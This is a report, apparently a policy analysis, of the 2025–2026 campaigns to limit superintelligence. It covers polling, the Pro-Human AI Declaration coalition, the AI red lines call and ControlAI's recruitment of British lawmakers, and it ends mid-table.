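- Two-thirds of Americans (66%) wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Navigator is a progressive polling project, but 61% of the Republicans in its sample agreed, as did 62% of frequent AI users. The overall figure had risen six points since December 2025.
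- A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found that 74% of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026).
- Quinnipiac University asked 1,202 adults about independent safety standards, and 86% supported them even if they slowed development, according to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026).

Cross-partisan support for doing more about AI looks solid, since it doesn't depend on one pollster or phrasing. But those polls don't distinguish support for a binding limit from support for a weaker rule. The evidence that Americans want to prohibit superintelligence comes largely from FLI, which has encouraged independent researchers to run more surveys.

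### Britain and other countries

In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults about AI for ControlAI. About 60% favoured outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI, and 87% favoured a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. YouGov is a reputable pollster, but ControlAI chose the subject and had an interest in the answers.

The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research bodies, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 and found that 72% would feel more comfortable with AI if laws and regulations governed it, up from 62% about two years earlier. This survey was more independent than the other British polling, but its question was vaguer, as was also the case in the United States.

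Researchers at the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025, and 70% thought AI needed regulation. Gallup's polling in 37 countries nevertheless found more optimism than concern about AI overall, although *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) noted high levels of worry in Western countries. This could make it harder for campaigners to win a treaty, since some of the governments whose support they need would face much less public alarm than the US or British governments.

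### Wording, trade-offs and China

Public support for limiting AI can shift by several points depending on how a poll words the question. In spring 2023, soon after FLI's open letter, YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a pause on some AI research, depending on the framing. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, used its own wording in April and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. A majority supported a pause in both polls, but a lawmaker would reasonably treat 51% and 61% differently.

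Adding detail to a survey question sometimes raises support for speeding AI up more than support for slowing it down. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), an American group that favours regulation, asked people whether they would rather slow AI down or speed it up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that 72% chose slowing down and 8% chose speeding up. When the question was more detailed, the share choosing to slow down stayed at 72%, but the share choosing to speed up rose to 15%. The detail seems to have persuaded some undecided people to favour faster progress.

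Several pollsters have asked people to weigh AI safety against speed of development, and respondents favour safety by wide margins. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on keeping the United States ahead in technology, polled Americans in spring 2025. Eighty per cent wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development, and 9% wanted development as fast as possible even with fewer rules. This is stronger evidence than most such polls provide because the think tank, given its mission, might have hoped for the opposite result.

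Slower progress isn't much of a drawback to someone who already thinks AI is moving too fast. Opponents of a ban would point to other drawbacks. When Navigator asked people what made them hopeful about AI, half chose its possible benefits for health and science. Support for a ban might be quite different if pollsters told respondents that a ban could delay a cancer treatment.

Competition with China is the trade-off that matters most in Congress. In 2024, AIPI asked voters to choose between a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, and moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. Three-quarters of Democrats and three-quarters of Republicans chose the careful approach. But the question presented caution as a way to protect the country from its enemies, so respondents could be both cautious and hawkish. The careful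 option gave them no reason to consider Mike Johnson's argument that caution itself gives China the advantage.

The AP-NORC poll offers a less loaded comparison. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly under half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). But respondents rated each goal separately and could call both important. To measure how much the China argument reduces support for a ban, a pollster would have to ask a random half of the sample about the ban, and ask the other half the same question after telling them that China might not stop.

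### Experiments with messages about risk

ControlAI wants people to worry about extinction specifically, which is harder to persuade them to do than to worry about some other risks. FLI cites a March 2025 YouGov survey in which 37% of American adults were concerned that AI could end the human race and 74% were concerned that it could concentrate power in technology companies. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told Quinnipiac University (2026) that they expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, so a campaign about jobs starts with about twice as many people who already agree as a campaign about extinction.

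Some critics fear that warnings about human extinction from AI distract people from harms AI is already causing. In a 2025 paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned participants to read headlines about catastrophic risks, about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. In every group, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

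This is good news for coalitions whose members have different fears, because a union probably doesn't lose its audience when another member talks about extinction. But the experiments measured concern just after people read headlines. They didn't test whether the concern lasted, whether a reply from the industry would weaken it, or whether it would change anyone's vote.

### How much voters care

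Salience is how much attention the public and media give an issue, and how much it weighs in people's votes. Navigator has the most useful trend on AI's salience, because it repeatedly asked people to choose the five issues on which the president and Congress should focus. The share of Americans choosing AI rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue's share grew as much that year. By October AI was level with crime and taxes, but 61% chose inflation and the cost of living.

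Any one-month change may be partly noise, but a tripling in ten months almost certainly isn't. Most of the rise came after the summer, when the superintelligence bills appeared and the heads of some AI companies called for a slowdown. It is hard to know whether campaigners caused the rise or benefited from news they had little to do with.

Other polls give higher and lower figures because their questions differ. When AP-NORC asked 1,119 adults in October which issues were among the most important to their vote, 35% included AI, according to EconoTimes. But people could name as many issues as they liked, and 85% named the economy. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September poll of 1,502 registered voters, conducted for a group that Alex Bores, a prominent advocate of AI safety laws, had launched. Half the voters thought AI was moving too fast, yet AI came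 last on a list of 13 issues they said they cared about. The group wants AI to matter to voters, so it had little reason to understate their concern.

The strictest test of how much an issue matters to voters is a poll question that allows only one answer. On election day in November, about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026). That left roughly three in ten for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration, the war with Iran and AI.

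Data centres arouse stronger feelings than AI models do, probably because people can see them. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reported that in a poll of 3,917 registered voters around the start of October, 61% disliked elected officials who supported building data centres in their area and 8% liked such officials. In the November exit polls, large majorities of voters opposed having a data centre in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). But campaigners can't simply count these voters as supporters of a limit on frontier AI, because a voter who is angry about electricity bills may be satisfied if the company builds somewhere else, where it can train the same model.

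Even voters who care about AI may not know whom to vote for. In July 2026, the Pew Research Center found that 51% of adults agreed with neither party on AI policy. In September, AP-NORC found that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. That weakens any electoral threat, although a party could gain by taking a clear position first.

Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found that in April only 6% of senior congressional staff expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues in November, while 93% named the cost of living. They may have been right, as Navigator's figure was 7% in December and only 11% in August, even with five choices instead of three.

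### Does public opinion change policy?

Political scientists disagree about how often legislatures do what the public wants. The most cited pessimistic study is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in national policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among people richer than 90% of the population. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed the change.

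The views of middle-income people predicted policy fairly well on their own, but their estimated effect fell almost to zero once Gilens and Page accounted for the affluent and interest groups. It was 0.03, compared with 0.76 for the affluent and 0.56 for interest groups on the same scale. The government adopted about 18% of changes that a fifth of the affluent supported, and about 45% of those that four-fifths of them supported. American institutions also favour the status quo. Even when around 80% of the public wanted a change, the government adopted it only about 43% of the time.

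Critics have mostly attacked the comparison between middle-income and affluent people. The two groups' views were so similar, with a correlation of 0.78, that it is difficult to separate their influence statistically. In 2015, Omar Bashir used simulations to argue that the method could miss real influence by ordinary citizens, and noted that the full model explained only about 7% of the variation in outcomes. In 2017, Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reexamined the same 1,779 questions and found that majorities of the two groups agreed on about 90% of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53% of the time and the middle-income group 47%.

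Gilens answers that ordinary people may be getting what they want only because richer people happen to want it too. If so, campaigners should find out whether affluent Americans support a limit on AI. There is a hint that they may be less keen. In Navigator's October survey, people who felt confident about their own finances or the national economy were more often hopeful about AI than anxious (44% to 29%), while those who felt economically anxious were more often anxious about AI than hopeful (49% to 23%). But people who feel confident don't necessarily have high incomes, and people who are hopeful about AI can still want rules.

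The sociologist Paul Burstein has been more optimistic about the public's influence. In a 2003 review of 30 studies, he found that public opinion had a detectable effect on policy in about three-quarters of the estimates. The effect remained when researchers accounted for interest groups and elites, and it was stronger on issues the public cared about. In 2006, however, Burstein argued that such estimates were too high. The studies depend on polls, which mainly cover prominent issues, so they leave out most of the obscure questions on which legislators can safely ignore the public.

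If Burstein is right about salience, raising the share of Americans who see AI as a priority from 21% to 40% would probably help a bill more than raising support for regulation from 66% to 85%. But it would be harder, because AI would have to replace health care or jobs among people's priorities. The technical parts of a bill, such as the threshold above which a developer needs a licence, will probably stay obscure even if AI becomes a major issue.

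These studies compare opinion with policy after the fact, so they can't rule out that something else influenced both. Daniel Butler and David Nickerson ran an experiment instead. In 2008 New Mexico's governor called a special legislative session to consider spending proposals. Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who received the results were much more likely to vote as their constituents wanted.

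This is stronger evidence of cause and effect than any correlation, but it comes from a small and favourable case. New Mexico's lower house has only 70 members. The issue was new, legislators knew little about voters' views on it, and they did not have to take on some of the richest companies in the world. A member of Congress who already knows that most constituents want AI regulated would learn less from another poll.

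Legislators may also not read the poll. In two field experiments reported in 2021, Joshua Kalla and Ethan Porter invited 2,346 American legislators to use an online dashboard of their constituents' opinions. Only 11% opened it despite repeated reminders, and those who did were no better afterwards at judging what their constituents thought. If campaigners only publish a favourable poll, lawmakers will probably not respond to it soon.

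## Uniting organisations that disagree on other matters

Lawmakers who ignore polls may still take a call from a union or church with members in their district. Campaigners have therefore tried to unite such organisations behind shared texts on AI. The broadest American attempt is probably the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. Its endorsers include Ralph Nader, a former left-wing presidential candidate, and Glenn Beck, a conservative broadcaster. Winning both endorsements took money, a series of workshops, and wording that committed them to fairly little.

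### Building the Pro-Human AI Declaration

A coalition needs a convener to invite members and, usually, pay for meetings. FLI, which has more than 35 full-time staff, filled this role for the declaration. Its chair, Max Tegmark, helped coordinate the project, according to Dawn. FLI also had a head start on recruitment. Steve Bannon, a White House strategist in Trump's first term, Susan Rice, national security adviser under Obama, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio had signed its superintelligence statement the previous October, and all three also endorsed the declaration.

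FLI seems to have looked for supporters whom each political camp already trusted. Those Hardin lists include the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, and the Congress of Christian Leaders. Progressive Democrats of America and the consumer group Public Citizen joined from the other side. Union supporters included the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, an arm of the largest American union federation. Politicians who fear looking like allies of Bernie Sanders or Bannon can point to a supporter their own party trusts, such as Beck for Republicans or the AFT for Democrats.

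The members wrote the text at several in-person workshops, then met in New Orleans to ratify it. Meeting in person is slow and expensive, but it lets groups find out what the others can't accept before anyone takes a public position. Hardin gives no vote count, so outsiders can't tell how much of the text came from the unions and churches and how much from FLI.

The result was 33 principles grouped into five themes: keeping humans in charge, preventing a few companies or governments from gaining too much power, protecting experiences such as childhood and family life, preserving personal freedom, and holding AI companies accountable. Most members can find their own concern among them. Religious conservatives get a defence of family bonds and religious practice, parents get a ban on exploiting children's emotional attachment to chatbots, and progressives get opposition to monopolies. The drafters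 also left out details that would have divided the members. One principle is that AI's economic benefits should be shared broadly, but the drafters didn't specify whether through taxes, wages or lower prices.

Even so, 33 principles is a lot to agree on. If an organisation had a 5% chance of objecting to each one, independently of the others, it would have only an 18% chance of accepting the whole list. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) avoids this problem by asking for less than full agreement. In the version dated 26–28 January, signatories only "agree with the spirit" of the principles. The Future of Life Institute alone put its name to the preamble, in which it accuses an "influential fringe" of wanting to replace humanity.

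The AFL-CIO Tech Institute was more cautious still. It published a separate statement, also titled *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is now on the campaign's website. The institute supported the spirit of the principles and endorsed the five themes, then added eight policies of its own, including stronger collective bargaining, copyright protection and worker training. None of the eight mentions superintelligence. A separate statement like this lets an organisation join without renegotiating the shared text, but a lawmaker who sees only the list of names won't know about the reservations.

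FLI launched the declaration on 4 March with a poll showing that the principles were popular. It had just begun an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, with a budget of up to $8 million. The adverts ran first in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, all of which had US Senate elections that November. FLI ran the campaign in its own name, so the unions and churches didn't have to agree on the adverts as well.

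### Keeping the coalition together

A declaration is easy to forget within a week of its launch, so the organisers have to keep giving its supporters something to do. One task was collecting more names. Hardin's release mentioned a little over 100 individual endorsers, and by December 2026 the website listed 908 people and 313 organisations. On the site, endorsers are asked to use an institutional email address if they can, which helps FLI check who they are.

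The public can sign a separate petition from Ekō, a progressive online campaign group. Ekō's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) promises to deliver the signatures to policymakers to give "brave lawmakers a political mandate" to act. Another version, *Pro Human Declaration*, sets a target of one million signatures. That many signatures from around the world would attract attention, but members of Congress would want to know how many came from their own districts.

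The biggest event was the Pro-Human Assembly, which FLI held in Washington on 15 September 2026. *Hit the brakes* (Stan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that several hundred people attended. The organisers wanted to persuade Congress to act faster, according to NPR's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon to share a stage to promote curbs* (2026). *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) previewed a line-up that included the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn, Greg Casar, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco, the head of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had quit Anthropic over safety fears.

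Although the speakers agreed that AI companies needed stronger oversight, they wanted quite different things from government:

- Sanders asked Trump to negotiate a treaty with China that would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.
- Bannon thought Congress would take too long to pass a law and wanted executive action. He also wanted to cut China off from American-made chips.
- Randi Weingarten, the AFT's president, wanted politicians to treat safety as being as important as innovation. She offered an agreement between teachers' unions and Microsoft on student data as an example of a solution.
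- Megan Garcia, whose son died by suicide after interacting with a chatbot, wanted Congress to protect children from both social media and AI.

Sanders and Bannon might hinder each other. A treaty needs China's cooperation, and a chip embargo would probably make that harder to win, though a tough negotiator might use the embargo as leverage. A lawmaker who wanted to do what the Assembly asked would have struggled to know where to start.

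### A different coalition with a similar name

On the day of the Assembly, more than 50 organisations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition. Project Liberty, a group founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, announced it in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition is separate from the declaration's signatories, though the two are easily confused, partly because FLI's Anthony Aguirre co-founded the coalition. It has its own chief executive, Tomicah Tillemann, and a steering committee made up of FLI, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network, Ergo Impact and the Canadian research institute Mila.

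The Pro-Human AI Coalition has five workstreams, most of which have little to do with limits: coordinating policy work at state, federal and international level; helping countries other than the United States and China work together on AI; designing AI systems that are "safe, open, and fair"; finding messages that move people to act; and creating demand for better products. Members include the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy think tank, and an AI governance group at Oxford. An organisation could join to help build a competitor to ChatGPT without wanting to prohibit anything, so campaigners shouldn't count the coalition's 50 members as supporters of a ban.

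### Two shorter texts

FLI's October 2025 superintelligence statement is a single 30-word sentence that makes a much stronger demand than most of the declaration does, yet it drew a wide range of people. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Harry and Meghan, Bannon, and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories. The AI Safety Newsletter called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

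This suggests that a coalition can be broad and still ask for something difficult. But most of the well-known signatories spoke for themselves. A union president who signs for the union has to answer to a board and to members who may never have heard of superintelligence. The number of signatures is also a poor guide to commitment. The Future of Life Institute reported more than 15,000 on the first day, and the total later passed 50,000. plex (2025) noted in *Statement on Superintelligence* that people could also sign through Ekō, apparently with less checking, and that those names counted towards the total.

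The statement is short partly because it leaves the hard questions open. It doesn't define superintelligence or specify how to measure "broad scientific consensus" or "strong public buy-in". Its signatories also describe it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", because it only required adequate safety measures first.

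One of the declaration's principles repeats the October statement almost word for word, with one change. The statement would keep the prohibition until scientists agreed that superintelligence *will* be developed safely, whereas the declaration requires them to agree only that it *can* be. If researchers found a safe method but several companies refused to use it, the declaration's condition might be met but the statement's would not. The drafters may not have intended this difference, but company lawyers would notice it if the wording appeared in a statute.

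The Global Call for AI Red Lines took another approach. A red line is a prohibition on an AI system or use that everyone considers unacceptable, whatever its benefits. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) started the call with The Future Society, a non-profit, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI in California. They released it on 22 September 2025, at the start of the UN General Assembly's main week. Its signatories urge governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms" already in place.

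More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. The signatories included two former heads of state or government and a co-founder of OpenAI. The organisers deliberately did not endorse any particular red line, leaving the choice to scientists and diplomats. Their announcement on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, offers examples such as keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions and prohibiting systems that can copy themselves without permission. One organiser recalled that some colleagues had expected to finish the project within ten days of a summit in Paris in February 2025. It took about seven months.

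### What happened to the red lines deadline

Governments had not agreed on red lines by 5 December 2026 and had almost no chance of doing so before the end of the month.

The organisers' timetable was less ambitious than their demand. They suggested that states endorse some initial red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a new UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, help define them by July. By December, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even if every step had worked, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of the year, and there would have been no treaty to enforce.

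The early steps produced little. After the Indian summit, the human rights group Global Partners Digital warned that AI governance was drifting into a void, as it recalled in *Drawing the Line* (2026). The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, opened it by saying that societies were undergoing an experiment "without a plan, and without consent" (United Nations in Ukraine, *New Global Dialogue Urges to Shape AI Around People, Rights, and Trust*, 2026). In September the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, was still asking countries to agree on red lines (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026).

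AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in that month's General Assembly debate, compared with five four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France also convened the Security Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. But the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the meeting that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance". France has mixed motives. President Macron called for the capacity to audit AI models but also said that France would take part in the race to build them, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

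Twenty-one countries, including the Netherlands, called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI. This was the closest thing to the organisers' group of willing states. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026) noted that neither the United States nor China joined the call. A rule binding only those 21 countries would leave most of the leading laboratories free to continue.

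The AI resolution moving through the General Assembly in late November was not the one the organisers had in mind. Russia proposed it with co-sponsors including Belarus and North Korea, and it leaves out military AI, according to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026). It would affirm the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. A committee approved it by 79 votes to 57 over American and European objections, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. On 23 November Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, which would be by late November 2027, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

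The call helped spread the idea. Bengio presented it to the Security Council in the week of its launch, and its organisers counted about 300 mentions in the media. Agreement on where to draw the "red lines" came much more slowly than agreement on the phrase. The organisers kept working on the details, and The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) describes a follow-up meeting with closed-door sessions.

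### Breadth against precision

The more exactly a coalition describes what it wants, the more members it is likely to lose. The declaration kept its members partly by mixing a few strict limits on frontier AI with many milder ideas. None of the 33 principles has legal force, but some would become binding limits if a legislature enacted them with penalties:

| Kind of principle | Examples from the declaration | Would it limit frontier AI? |
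|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | No superintelligence until it is safe and has public support; no AI designed to copy itself or resist shutdown | Yes |
| Approval or design rule | Independent review before anyone develops AI that might be uncontrollable; a working off-switch | Yes, if a regulator can refuse permission |
| Consumer protection | Testing chatbots for harm to mental health before release; no exploiting children's attachment | Mostly not, though it would restrict some products |
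| Disclosure | Labels on AI-generated content; honest descriptions of what a system can do | No |
| Liability | Legal responsibility for defects; criminal penalties for executives in extreme cases | Not directly, but it might deter some development |
| General aim | Broadly shared prosperity; AI that solves real problems | No |

On this reading, only four principles clearly limit frontier AI, all under the theme of keeping humans in charge. A lawmaker could cite the declaration when voting for chatbot labels without supporting any limits on the laboratories. Congress can also respond to worry about AI with measures that aren't on the list. In the week of the Assembly, the House was preparing to vote on a bill to shield households from the energy costs of data centres, which NPR described as a nod to voters' anxiety.

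Even the strict principles need a lot of work before they could become law. Both the declaration and the red lines organisers' examples would prohibit AI that improves itself without human permission. A commenter on the LessWrong announcement pointed out that laboratories already use AI to write code and evaluate models, and that a person who approves whatever the AI proposes might not slow it down much. The commenter suggested prohibiting a dangerous level of ability instead of a research method. A legislator would have to choose between the two approaches, and some coalition members who accept the general principle would probably object to either version.

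The vagueness also lets people sign who seem to be doing what the text opposes. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has endorsed the declaration, although he had announced a team in November 2025 to build what he called "humanist superintelligence". He may think his version would meet the declaration's conditions, and he has obvious reasons to like its principle against legal personhood for AI, since he is a prominent critic of the idea that AI could be conscious. But because people competing to build superintelligence can sign, a signature is weak evidence that someone supports stopping the race.

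It is therefore hard to say which members back a ban. Bannon, Beck, Rice and Bengio clearly back at least a conditional one, because they also signed the October statement. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute has pointedly not backed even a conditional ban. For most of the 313 organisations, the declaration alone doesn't show whether they support a ban, and their response to an actual bill is a better test.

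A coalition can also make a precise demand by asking for very little. In September 2026, more than two dozen groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish its voluntary framework on AI security (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). An official could easily tell whether the government had complied, but publishing a voluntary policy would not have limited anyone.

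There is a reasonable case for starting with a broad declaration. Groups that have never worked together need time to build trust, and a declaration gives their leaders a reason to meet. An organiser can later ask each member whether they would support a bill based on the strictest principle. This works only if the organiser is willing to lose some signatories, which is difficult for a campaign that has spent months advertising how many it has.

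### Reliance on a few funders

FLI organised the October statement, the declaration, the adverts and the Assembly, commissioned the best-known polls, and helped to found the separate coalition. The American campaign for a ban would look much smaller without FLI.

FLI's money has come largely from technology fortunes. Elon Musk gave it $10 million in 2015 for research on AI safety, and in 2021 the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin gave it tokens then worth about $665 million on paper. Other supporters of the declaration also depend on rich founders, Project Liberty on McCourt and the Omidyar Network on the founder of eBay. Opponents can easily present a movement against billionaires as the project of a few other billionaires, especially since Ekō's petition names Musk as one of the villains.

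Dependence on one convener creates two further problems. If FLI changed its priorities or ran into trouble, probably no union or church would pay for the next Assembly. A lawmaker also can't treat 313 endorsements as 313 independent judgements if one organisation solicited most of them. Grants from FLI to endorsers would weaken the evidence further, so a sceptical lawmaker could reasonably ask which of them had received any.

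Aguirre describes the movement as an "immune response" to the AI companies and the declaration as a guide for ordinary Americans who are already fighting them. This is partly fair, since the AFT and SAG-AFTRA existed long before FLI, are funded by their members' dues, and had their own disputes over AI. But somebody has to pay for the workshops, and a union is unlikely to do so when every other member of the coalition would benefit as much. AI companies fund joint projects too. In 2025 Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to put $23 million into an AI training academy for teachers, run with the AFT. The union still endorsed the declaration, so a company's money doesn't necessarily buy agreement, and FLI's may not either.

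### Present harms and extinction

Some members joined because of what AI is already doing to workers and children, and others because they think it could kill everyone. The two groups can want the same rule for incompatible reasons. In its side statement, the AFL-CIO Tech Institute wrote that people "must recognize the limitations that exist for this technology" and that it doesn't replace workers' knowledge and experience. Campaigners against superintelligence instead fear that AI will soon exceed people at nearly everything. A company could try to divide the two groups by drawing attention to this disagreement.

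Conveners have handled this mostly by choosing words that both groups can accept. The red lines organisers debated mentioning extinction but decided against it. One explained on LessWrong that the word would have kept most of the heads of state and organisations from signing. The organisers wrote instead about losing "meaningful human control", because that loss comes before most of the worst outcomes, including extinction, and early signatories had found it more concrete.

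One commenter on the forum was disappointed that the examples left out superintelligence, and another worried that the omission would make it seem too fringe to discuss. The organiser answered that a red line against self-improvement would stop the systems that come before superintelligence. ControlAI, by contrast, insists on naming extinction. The organisers' choice probably won them more signatures. It is much less clear whether it makes a strong treaty more likely, because a diplomat who has never heard the argument about extinction has little reason to accept an expensive limit.

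The compromise can also leave signatories with different understandings of what they signed. The red lines that Global Partners Digital calls for are prohibitions on AI that poses unacceptable risks to human rights. A government could meet that demand by outlawing some kinds of surveillance, without slowing the development of more capable models.

A deal in Congress would strain the coalition more than any dispute over wording. Leaders could offer a child-safety law in exchange for pre-empting state rules on AI, and parents' groups might be tempted to accept. Garcia has already rejected the idea, telling Curi that parents would not "trade lives" by accepting a bad AI law to get a good one on children's safety. But she said this before anyone had to vote on such a deal, and other groups may decide differently.

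### Capture by one party

A cross-partisan coalition can become one party's campaign without anyone planning it, and by the autumn of 2026 there were signs of this. Sanders and Casar had written the leading bill, and the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the Assembly. Weingarten said she hoped Democratic politicians would promise more on AI safety and so "turn the tide" in the election. One version of the Ekō petition accuses tech billionaires of "infiltrating the highest levels of government", which is hard to read as neutral under a Republican president.

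If voters come to see a limit on AI as a Democratic idea, the conservatives on the list will give Republican lawmakers less political cover for supporting it. This matters because a federal bill would probably need some Republican votes to overcome a filibuster.

To avoid division, the organisers relied mainly on the guest list, putting Blackburn, Bannon and evangelical leaders on the same programme as Sanders and the unions. They wrote that "centering our common humanity" would keep the event a place of trust. Garcia hoped that both parties would treat AI as a central issue. The petition's language may also be less divisive than it looks, because hostility to tech billionaires is common on the populist right. Bannon told Curi that "the Oligarchs" had lied about the dangers of AI. The language is more likely to put off conservatives who admire business, including many Republicans in Congress.

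The coalition's best-known conservatives, Bannon and Beck, hold no office. Bannon expects Congress to be too slow, so he wants the president to act, but Trump has said he wants to encourage AI, not restrict it. A Republican member of Congress who watched the Assembly would have heard one of Trump's most famous supporters call for restrictions on AI, but not for a vote on a bill.

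## Recruiting lawmakers one by one in Britain and Canada

ControlAI has taken a more direct route than the organisers of the Pro-Human AI Declaration. Its staff meet members of parliament individually, tell them that superintelligence could cause human extinction, and ask them to publicly support legal limits. They started in Britain, which Andrea (2026), writing for ControlAI, called "our proof of concept". The group recruited British lawmakers quickly. In September 2026, one of them introduced a bill to ban superintelligence, but the government refused to back it.

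### How ControlAI recruits a lawmaker

The process starts with cold contact. ControlAI knew nobody in Parliament in December 2024, so it wrote to everyone there. Lawmakers who reply get a briefing on extinction risk, online or in person.

The staff then ask the lawmaker to sign a four-sentence statement, which lgonza reproduces. It first notes that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of AI companies have called extinction risk a global priority. It then distinguishes specialised AI, which helps science and the economy, from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security". It ends with a call for Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

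The statement is fairly easy for MPs to sign. Labour MPs are only asking a Labour government to keep its word, and MPs who like the AI industry can point to the statement's praise for specialised AI. The statement does not specify what the regulation should forbid.

After that, ControlAI encourages signatories to speak out publicly and then to use their powers in Parliament, by securing debates, proposing amendments or introducing bills. The group thinks of the process as a funnel, because some lawmakers drop out at every stage.

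### The figures to May 2026

By 5 May 2026, about sixteen months after the first approaches, 125 lawmakers had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures. About three staff lobbied UK parliamentarians, recruiting an average of roughly 2.6 signatories each per month. ControlAI employed between 9 and 15 people in total, and dividing by all of them gives a rate between 0.5 and 0.9. This lower rate understates the lobbyists' productivity, since some of those people worked on publicity or in other countries, but the three lobbyists did benefit from their colleagues' work.

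The 46 or 47 MPs who signed made up about 7% of the Commons. lgonza puts the share of all parliamentarians at 8.9%, but seems to have divided all 125 signatories by the membership of the two Westminster houses, even though 32 of the signatories sit in neither. Without those 32, the share is about 6.6%.

ControlAI held more than 160 meetings, including one with the prime minister's office. When it briefed politicians who weren't already supporters, about 48.5% went on to sign. That rate is impressive for such an alarming message, but it applies only to people who agreed to meet. Westminster has roughly 1,400 members, so nearly nine in ten never had a meeting. Those who accepted were probably more curious about AI than their colleagues, so ControlAI can't expect half of the others to sign.

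The briefings also don't account for all the signatures. A 48.5% success rate over 160 meetings would produce about 78. The other 47 or so lawmakers would have signed by email or before their meeting started, and lgonza attributes only five to ten signatures to messages from constituents. Some of those 47 may already have known the argument, and others may have signed without much thought.

Recruitment may have slowed since then. ControlAI had more than 110 supporters by January 2026 and 125 by May, and it was still advertising "over 125" in August. It may not have updated the number, or it may have run short of lawmakers who were easy to persuade.

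### A comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and a co-author compared ControlAI with eight British campaigns that they considered well known and relatively successful. They concluded that ControlAI's was among the fastest and most efficient they had found, and that it deserved more funding. They also disclosed a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and counts some ControlAI staff among its founders. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft.

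Two of the campaigns are hard to compare with ControlAI's because one recruited local councillors and the other collected pledges from voters. The table gives lgonza's figures for the other six. Dividing the number of recruits by the staff time spent on Parliament gives a rough measure of efficiency.

| Campaign | Lawmakers | Time | Parliamentary staff | Recruits per staff-month | What lawmakers did |
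|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | About 3 | 2.6 | Signed a statement |
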